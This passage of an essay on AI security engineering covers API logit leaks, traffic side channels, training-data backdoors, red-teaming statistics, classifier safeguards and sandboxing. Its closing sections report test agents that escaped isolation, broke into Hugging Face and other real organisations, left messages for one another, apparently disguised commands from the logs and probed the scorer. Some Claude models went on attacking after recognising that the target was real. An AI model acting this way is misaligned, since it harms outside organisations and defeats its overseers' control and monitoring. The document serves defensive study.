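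The consequence is easier to see in a model with V = 5 and d = 2. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (1, −1). If the hidden state is (a, b), the five logits are a, b, a + b, 2a − b and a − b. Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5, 2) |
| Second | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0, −1) |
| Third | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 10, 5) |

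An outsider who sees only the last column can still discover that the third list is twice the first minus the second, and that the list for any further prompt is also a weighted sum of the first two. Although each list has five numbers, the lists vary in only two independent directions, so the outsider learns that d is 2 without seeing a hidden state.

If the logits for n prompts form the columns of a table Q, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden states. The rank of Q (its number of independent columns) cannot exceed d, and with enough varied prompts it will normally equal d.

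*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) proves the same for probabilities, which most services return instead of logits. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus an amount that is the same for every token, so the probabilities preserve the differences between logits.

The outsider can also learn most of what is in W. Side by side, the first two lists form a table of five rows and two columns. This table equals W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two table G. He cannot recover W exactly, because a model with the output layer WG and suitably altered hidden states would give identical answers.

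Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. Rounding errors blur the count of independent directions in a real model, so they measured how strongly the outputs varied in each direction and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with d = 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. On GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of the official 768, and it turned out that the model really does use only 757. Their results for OpenAI's models included these:

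| Model | d | Cost of finding d | Cost of recovering the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were right. No one had extracted precise information of this kind from a commercial language model before, but the loss was small. The attack mainly exposed d, which often gives a clue to a model's total size, and a thief who copied all the weights would gain far more. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get beyond the last layer and no immediate practical use for what they had extracted.

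The leak came from two options that OpenAI and Google offered their customers. One returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and the other let a customer raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to restrict a model to a fixed set of answers. A customer could combine the two to reconstruct the complete list of logits. Carlini and colleagues told the companies before publishing, and both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive, so the prices in the table apply to early 2024.

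An engineer who knew that something was leaking, but not why, might have hidden the log-probabilities but still let customers adjust logits. This would have slowed the attack without stopping it. The best method would have needed 3.7 requests for each logit instead of 0.25, or about fifteen times as many. Replacing the adjustments with a list of forbidden tokens would have prevented the attack.

Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still return the scores of the twenty most likely tokens, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026). In tests that imitated this access, classifiers trained on those scores recovered information that people might expect to stay inside the model, and as few as 100 examples were enough to beat guessing. Whoever decides what an interface returns therefore has to consider what a customer could calculate from it.

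### Encrypted replies that reveal their subject

A security engineer would be more likely to suspect the next weakness, because it is a side channel, a leak through something other than the intended output. Eavesdroppers have long been able to recognise websites from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. To see how much a chatbot leaks this way, the engineer has to know that a model produces one token at a time and that many services send each token as soon as it is ready.

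The usual encryption for web traffic hides a message's content but not its length, because it adds a small fixed number of bytes. If it adds 50 bytes, a reply that begins "I recommend rest" might travel as packets of 51, 60 and 55 bytes. Somebody watching the café's wireless network can subtract 50 from each to get the token lengths.

In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences from the lengths of their tokens. They reconstructed 27 per cent of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53 per cent, according to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, responded by adding filler of random length to each token.

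McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two researchers at Microsoft, then examined in *Whisper Leak* whether an eavesdropper could pick out one subject even when a service sends tokens in groups. They sent 100 wordings of a question about the legality of money laundering to each of 28 commercial models, repeating each wording 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings alone and tested them on wordings not used in training. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98 per cent on a scale where 100 means that it never confuses the two kinds of conversation.

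A real eavesdropper would face far more unrelated traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. They calculated that, for 17 models, a classifier could find between 5 and 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms. The classifier was less precise on the other models. With GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, an eavesdropper who wanted to find 5 per cent of the targets would get about 90 false alarms for each correct one.

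The claim of no false alarms rests on rather little data. A classifier that wrongly flags one unrelated conversation in 10,000 would have about a 31 per cent chance of showing no false alarms even in a test on all 11,716 unrelated questions. If that classifier found a fifth of the targets in the projected traffic, only about one in six of the conversations it flagged would be targets. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. They also expect that an eavesdropper with more training data, or with several conversations from the same person, would do better than they did.

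McDonald and Bar Or tried three fixes, none of which solved the problem completely. On GPT-4o mini, one of the most exposed models, random filler lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, and grouping tokens in fives lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8. Inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Grouping worked much better on most of the other models they tested. They think random filler probably removes the practical risk from current attack techniques, but not necessarily from future ones. OpenAI and xAI had deployed fixes by August 2025, and Mistral did so in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied.

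Later work has found more that an eavesdropper might learn. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy and which of six types of request was made with 76.7 per cent accuracy. It also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on, with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy.

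These figures probably overstate how well an attacker would do in practice. Pouryousef and colleagues ran small open models on their own server, and the classifier always chose from a list that contained the right answer. An eavesdropper on the internet would also encounter models and tasks that were not on the list.

Other leaks come from methods that make models faster. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them, so predictable text arrives sooner. Some services also store their work on earlier prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins the same way. As McDonald and Bar Or explain, an attacker who sends a prompt and gets an unusually quick reply may be able to infer what another customer asked. A company can close this second leak by keeping each customer's stored work separate, though this makes the service somewhat slower. An engineer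 who didn't know about the reuse would not recognize the quick replies as a leak.

### Poisoned training data

Attackers who cannot break into a product sometimes tamper with one of its components, which is called a supply-chain attack. Training data is a component too, and much of it comes from web pages that anybody can write. A security engineer would probably see that an attacker could poison this data, but might overestimate how much poisoned data the attack needs, because a few bad pages among billions seem unlikely to matter. Earlier researchers also commonly assumed that an attacker controlled a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent.

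Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In this case, the model would produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise behave normally.

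They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight, the usual ratio for getting the most from a given amount of computing power. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

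The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction penalty −ln(p) and rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged, and the measured increases exceeded 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. A share of 0.1 per cent would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

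A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the gibberish. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often a backdoor made a model answer harmful requests.

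Dilution does protect against more general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of its data, ε, grew. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model and the length of training. If a were 0.5, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 would cut the damage by a factor of 10. An engineer can therefore use the percentage of poisoned data to judge the risk to a model's overall quality, but not the risk of a hidden trigger.

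Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. In one experiment, extra training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Producing gibberish is also fairly harmless, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour would take more poisoned documents.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text that was 0.1 per cent poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When a request contained a certain ordinary kind of file path, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test requests, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability,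 so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

This result shows that later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. It does not show that 250 documents could take over an agent, because the 0.1 per cent share came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the agent issued the command for only 1.4 per cent of requests, and that figure comes from a single training run.

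Some effects of poisoning also last better than others. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment in which planted public comments made models favour one of two named things. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the preference, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the backdoor strongest in the largest model. Fine-tuning may correct a preference because the preference affects many ordinary answers, but miss a backdoor because the trigger never comes up. Nobody has published a test at the size of today's leading models, so it is hard to tell which trend would continue.

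The developer's first defence is to control where the training data comes from and screen it. This is difficult because an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, and a filter that caught 90 per cent of 2,500 would still leave 250. Hu and colleagues therefore put more trust in checks on what the agent does. They recommend sandboxes, narrow permissions, human approval for risky commands, and classifiers that examine an action before it runs. Most of these are ordinary security measures, and a company that uses someone else's model can apply them without knowing whether the training data was clean.

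### How much architecture an engineer needs to know

These cases require quite different amounts of machine learning knowledge. Every safety engineer should know that a model reads instructions and data as one sequence, and that markers separating them influence the model but don't guarantee how it will behave. She should also know that the model scores every possible next token, that servers often send replies one token at a time, and that later training may not remove what earlier training put in. None of this requires advanced mathematics. If a colleague proposed that the office assistant keep notes on the emails it reads, she should recognize that a stranger's instruction could end up in the notes and reach the model again the following week.

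The further knowledge a specialist needs depends on which part of the system she can change. Someone who designs a model's interface needs enough linear algebra to see why two harmless-looking options could expose the output layer. Someone who runs the servers needs to understand caching, speculative decoding and the grouping of tokens, as well as the network. People who build defences into a model or look for backdoors need practice in training models, because they can't learn how much of a backdoor fine-tuning leaves behind just by reading about it.

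An advertisement for the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* fits this last group. The team attacks the safeguards of leading models and studies data poisoning. The advertisement describes a good candidate as someone with hands-on research experience of language models, such as training, fine-tuning or evaluating them. It lists experience in AI security or red-teaming among the things strong candidates "may also have".

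Engineers at a company that only rents a model need to know less about its architecture and training. They cannot retrain the model, so they mainly need to understand how it fails and how to limit the consequences.

She can look up much of the rest when she needs it, including the values of d and V for an open model, the number of layers, the exact formula for attention, and the options a provider currently offers. She should check the date of what she finds, since OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the work on the output layer, and several providers changed how they send replies after *Whisper Leak*.

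## Testing whether a safeguard works

Once a company has built a safeguard, its engineers need to find out how often it fails and who could make it fail. Suppose the company that sells the office assistant adds a classifier to block requests for scam letters. An engineer types in twenty such requests, the classifier blocks them all, and the company releases the product. She has learned only that it blocks the twenty requests she thought of, and a fraudster, who has more time than she did, will think of others.

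### The procedure

A test needs a claim that could turn out to be false. "The classifier prevents fraud" is too vague to test. An engineer could claim that someone with an ordinary paid account and 40 hours, who knows how the classifier works, will get a usable scam letter in fewer than one attempt in 1,000. She also needs a claim about honest customers, for example that the classifier blocks fewer than one in 1,000 of their requests. She has to decide beforehand what counts as a usable letter, or the testers and developers will argue about it when the results come in.

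The engineer takes the attacker from the threat model and specifies what the attacker knows, what they can see (only the assistant's replies, or also the classifier's scores), and how much time, money and computing power they have. A classifier might withstand a bored teenager for an evening but fail against a criminal gang within a week, and both results are useful as long as no one confuses them.

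Testers then red-team the product, which means attacking it with permission. They log every attempt, including failures, so that the engineer can calculate the success rate. The engineer also measures how long the first success took and what share of legitimate requests the classifier blocked. After developers fix the flaws, the testers repeat the old attacks and try new ones, because a fix may stop one wording of an attack but not another.

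Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, calls these rounds break-fix cycles. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, team members Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) warn that a fix can introduce new risks, and they don't expect the work ever to be complete. The aim is to make an attack take more effort or money than the result is worth to the attacker. A modest obstacle may be enough to deter someone who wants a scam letter and could write one himself, but instructions for a chemical weapon call for a much larger obstacle.

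The team also plays users who mean no harm, such as a distressed person who asks a chatbot for advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when somebody has worked hard to get it.

Testers should attack the whole product as well as the model. In one of Microsoft's cases, an AI application for processing videos contained an outdated component, and an attacker who uploaded a malicious file might have reached the company's internal resources. Most security engineers would know this kind of flaw, but somebody who tested only the model would have missed it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case at Anthropic. The company's new classifiers flagged the model's answers to one tester, but a bug in the surrounding software went on sending up to 128 more tokens, which made it seem that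 the tester had beaten the classifiers completely.

### Attackers who know the design and adapt to it

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. He reasoned that an army can change a stolen key quickly but cannot easily replace a whole system that a deserter has described to the enemy. AI companies are in much the same position because staff change jobs, researchers publish papers and customers learn a lot by experimenting. Testers should therefore know how a safeguard works before they attack it.

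*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much secrecy helped one defence, MELON. MELON protects agents against prompt injection by running the model twice and comparing what it does each time, and it relies partly on a prompt that the attacker has not seen. An automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Testing only the first kind of attacker would have shown that MELON usually failed, but would have underestimated how often.

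Security engineers also expect an attacker to change his method when it fails, as Quintin Pope did in his argument about adaptation. Machine-learning researchers learned to expect this from image classifiers, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke newly published defences. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers forgot this when they turned to language models. Researchers now commonly test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against an automated attack that hasn't been adjusted to it.

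"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences, each against the attack judged most likely to work. The attacks got past all 12, with success rates above 90 per cent for most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two defences that rely on the wording or layout of the prompt had let through as little as 1 per cent of a standard set of attacks, but they let through more than 95 per cent of the attacks adapted to them. StruQ, the specially trained model that comes nearest to a parameterised query, failed in every case tested. The most resistant of four separate filters failed 71 per cent of the time.

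More than 500 people also attacked defences in a competition that Nasr and colleagues organised. On a selected subset of the tasks, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. This comparison favours the humans, because a success by any one of them counted for all. Automated attackers may also have improved since. In July 2026, MIT Technology Review described GPT-Red, which OpenAI built to find weaknesses in language models automatically, according to *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

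Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, however much computation it took. They accept that filters still stop unsophisticated attacks. A company that worries only about opportunists could reasonably use a filter, as long as it doesn't quote the near-zero figure as evidence that the filter stops more determined attackers.

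### What machine learning adds

A flaw in ordinary software usually works every time. A language model picks its tokens partly by chance, so the same attack might fail 99 times and succeed on the hundredth. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a tester who gets one harmful answer does not know how likely the prompt is to produce another. When they tested an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The engineer testing the scam classifier should repeat each attack and report how often it works.

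She also needs held-out data, examples that the developers did not use in training. A classifier can do well on attacks it has already seen without having learned anything that helps with new ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore set aside 5,681 attempts built with techniques that were not in the training data. Even if developers never train on a test set, its scores become less reliable when they keep using them to make choices. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined pairs of classifiers and chose the weighting for each pair that did best on the test set, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. For the best pair, equal weights did nearly as well, so the effect was probably small.

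Even good held-out data may differ from what customers later type, a problem known as distribution shift. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers increased refusals only slightly in general use but more noticeably on questions about chemistry. A company that tested on general traffic and sold the product to chemists would get more complaints than it expected. The developer can also cause a shift by releasing a new version of the model that phrases its answers in a style new to the classifier.

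The main drawback of most filters is that they wrongly refuse some requests. A classifier that blocked everything would pass any test made up only of attacks. Classifiers usually produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the product refuses. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also refuses more honest customers. An engineer comparing two classifiers should therefore first set them to refuse equally often. Cunningham and colleagues did this in several comparisons by setting each classifier to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

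### Three calculations

Suppose testers make 300 attempts on the scam classifier and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If every attempt independently has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.01. At any higher rate, 300 straight failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so she would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to support her claim of fewer than one success in 1,000.

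If an attacker succeeds 1 per cent of the time and makes 300 independent tries, his chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. Passing all 300 tests therefore does not rule out that an attacker would probably beat the classifier within 300 tries.

The remaining calculation concerns false alarms. Imagine a monitor that catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It screens 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful:

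| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | About 10,100 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take one person about 840 hours. Catching the one harmful request the safeguard missed would add one alarm, while cutting the false-flag rate to 0.01 per cent would remove about 9,000. The engineer should probably work on the false flags first, unless that missed request could be catastrophic.

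The first two calculations depend on the attempts being independent, and often they aren't. If testers try 30 ideas in ten wordings each and the wording makes no difference, their 300 attempts count as only 30, and the upper limit rises to about 10 per cent. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one researcher described a public dataset of more than 100 harmful actions, most of which restated others.

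A real attacker's attempts are not independent, because he learns from each failure. His chance of success may rise as he goes, and once something works he can use it again. The company can also close his account. If it does so after ten blocked requests, an attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success on each request has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding before he needs a new account.

The expected number of alarms in the table is correct even if the monitor's chances of catching each request are not independent, but the actual number may then be very different. If one person sends all 100 harmful requests in the same style, the monitor might catch all of them or none.

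### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's work on constitutional classifiers is unusual in reporting figures for attacks, wrong refusals and the computing power required. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. A language model writes many examples of both kinds, and developers train classifiers on them. In the 2025 design, one classifier reads the user's request and another reads the answer as the model produces it, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

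The classifiers target universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets round a model's safeguards, and a universal one works on most questions in an area, such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues focused on these because a novice would need reliable help with many separate steps.

"Constitutional Classifiers" describes a test in which 405 people were invited to attack a prototype. They were told how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90 per cent range 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed a jailbreak that worked on all ten.

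However, the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which few customers would accept. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version on a constitution about chemical weapons. It blocked 95 per cent of the held-out attack attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. But the human testers had not attacked this version, so it would be misleading to combine the thousands of hours of red-teaming and the low refusal rate into a claim about one system.

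Grading was also difficult. An automatic grader awarded points for details that an unrestricted model would have given, and the most successful testers mainly exploited the grader, so their answers were less useful than their scores implied. Cunningham and colleagues later found that a jailbreak can also make the model less capable. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent, and another cut it to 49 per cent. Testers who count every answer as a full success will exaggerate the danger, and those who use stricter or looser definitions of success than each other cannot compare their results. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that inconsistent judgements of harm affect comparisons between attacks, models and defences.

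Further testing of the 2025 design showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with one that reads the answer together with the request, which was harder to fool but cost 50 per cent more to run. They then reduced the cost by working in two stages. In the final system, a linear probe checks every conversation. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already calculated while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier to check again. A false alarm from the probe uses a little computing time but does not annoy a customer, so the developers can tolerate many.

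The table gives their results. A "serious break" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, again with at least half the detail.

| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
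| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is large and fairly clear. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction relative to the single classifier; relative to the 2025 design, it is about 29-fold. The improvement in refusals is less impressive. They compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the earlier paper's 0.38 per cent, but their own copy of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

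The evidence that the final system is the hardest to break is fairly weak, because it rests on a single serious break in 198,000 attempts. If the system were exactly as easy to break as the 2025 design, that many attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. This calculation also assumes that the attempts were independent. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through the work.

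The two-stage system without the probe shows how much test results depend on who does the testing. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A company that relied on the bounty programme alone would have overestimated the system's strength.

### When one of the skills is missing

An engineer who knows machine learning but not security might run 5,000 old attacks from a public dataset and find that 1 per cent succeed. The sample is large and she can calculate the uncertainty correctly, but none of the attacks was designed to break this particular safeguard. The defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* looked good on tests of this kind.

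An engineer who knows security but not machine learning might find an alarming way past a safeguard in an afternoon and report it with screenshots. In ordinary software this could be enough, because developers can usually reproduce a flaw and see its cause. With a machine learning model, they can't tell from screenshots whether the attack works half the time or once in 10,000 tries. They might respond by blocking every request that contains the word "invoice", and without testing legitimate requests they wouldn't notice how many customers this affected.

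Studies of practitioners suggest that it is tempting to test a safeguard only against old attacks. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* drew on interviews with 22 people who build or use datasets for red-teaming. All had a background in computer science, but only seven said they specialised in safety or security. Ten reused existing datasets, in some cases because this allowed a fair comparison with earlier work. That is a good reason in research, but tests on existing datasets tell a company little about how its safeguard would fare against an attacker who has read the same papers. Nineteen tested only single messages, although some interviewees said that models can be easier to mislead over a longer conversation.

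None of the 22 participants interviewed had worked with specialists from outside computer science on red-teaming. One admitted that only a professional could judge whether an answer about poison gas was accurate. Microsoft's team consults such specialists because it finds language models unreliable for making judgments about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. The interviews probably reflect practice at universities more than at companies, since fifteen of the participants were doctoral students and only three came from industry. The researchers also excluded datasets about security exploits, so they probably interviewed fewer security specialists.

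Practitioners seem to agree more on what a report should contain than on how to do the testing. CSET finds that methods vary widely and few standards exist. For *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, presented at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 AI red-teamers, who agreed that a report should give the threat model, the details of the method, the harms that testers produced and information that helps developers fix them. Without such details, a company's announcement that it has red-teamed its product means little. Feffer and Sinha (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

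A report on the scam classifier might say that testers with ordinary accounts, who knew the design, spent 200 hours and made 3,000 attempts based on 90 different ideas. Two attempts produced a usable letter, and the classifier blocked eight of 10,000 honest requests. The testers' success rate was about 0.07 per cent, below the target of one in 1,000 (0.1 per cent), but the 95 per cent upper limit is about 0.2 per cent. Even that limit assumes the attempts were independent, and they probably weren't, because they came from only 90 ideas. The engineer therefore cannot yet make her original claim. She should have the developers repair the two failures, then ask the testers for new ideas as well as more attempts.

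## Isolating models during training and testing, and protecting their weights

Before release, a company also tests what a model could do with its safeguards off, such as whether it could break into a computer network. Engineers switch off the classifiers and have the model attack practice targets as an agent. In a common format, capture the flag, the agent has to retrieve a secret string from another machine on a test network. With the classifiers off, little besides the sandbox protects outside computers. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during such tests.

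### How a sandbox works

Most of the tools for isolating models come from general security engineering. A container gives a program its own set of files and processes, but the program still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let the program escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, so a program has to get through another layer to reach the host machine's kernel. Virtual machines usually need more memory and start more slowly, which adds up over thousands of runs.

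Outbound network rules determine which addresses the sandbox can contact. The safest default is to block every address and then add exceptions. A coding task may need software packages, so many companies run an internal server that downloads packages from the internet and provides copies to the sandbox. The agent has no direct internet connection, but it can contact a server that has one.

Credentials should open one service for one run and expire soon afterwards, so they are of little use to anyone who finds them later. Software should carry a digital signature, which the machine checks before running the software. The signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, though the file may still be harmful. Logs belong on a separate machine, because an intruder who controls a computer can edit its records. A stop procedure names who can end a test and lists what they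 have to shut down. Killing the agent's process is not enough if the agent has already created accounts or started programs elsewhere.

Engineers developed these tools mainly for programs that do the same thing each time and for human intruders who get tired. An agent that fails one way tries another, and can continue for hours. It may find a flaw that nobody knew about, so installing every update does not make the sandbox safe. Companies also run many copies at once. If one run in 10,000 escapes, a test with 50,000 runs will produce about five escapes. One agent's discovery can also help the others if they find a way to share it.

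### The break-in at Hugging Face

In a technical report in August 2026, OpenAI described how agents had escaped from their test environment. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The agents had no direct internet access and got their software from an internal package server. They exploited unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet. There they found login credentials left exposed by users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories.

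The isolation had been failing for weeks. On 26 May, agents in training runs used the package server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed disallowed access around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving messages for each other on the package server, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, removed a shared credential and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again early the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

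The alarms worked, but the people who had to interpret them were the weak point. Scanning is normal in a hacking test, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of a more unusual sign, messages between supposedly isolated agents. It now says that recognising such behaviour can take specialists in alignment and post-training as well as security. The repair of 5 July was an example of what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia, because it closed the known routes but still relied on the assumption that agents without internet access could safely use a server that had it. OpenAI later removed the server from that research environment.

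The models also misbehaved, partly because of how they were trained. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among these. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning had rewarded agents for getting round the restrictions of their environment. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. A security engineer can try to contain a model like this, but finding the rewards that led to its behaviour takes someone who understands reinforcement learning.

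METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

METR and OpenAI disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were looking for the solutions online. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the secret strings, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. The disagreement matters in practice because hiding the answers better would do little to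 stop agents that already had them.

The two accounts of the logs are also hard to reconcile. METR estimates that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised as other commands, all in small experiments. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Until somebody explains the difference, it seems wise to record network traffic outside the agent's reach and compare it with the transcript.

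METR did not examine how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went or how the behaviour arose in training, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded these questions. Hugging Face has published its own account of the intrusion, but outsiders depend largely on OpenAI for information about the safeguards and the training. METR had far more material than three people could read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

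### Open connections at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. All six involved test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models for several AI companies. A misconfiguration had left the environments connected to the internet, so the models did not need to break out of them. Neither company had noticed the connection, and Anthropic's prompt stated that there was no internet access.

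Three models were involved. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs of this test, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, much like the criminal in the coding agent's threat model, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model had noted in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

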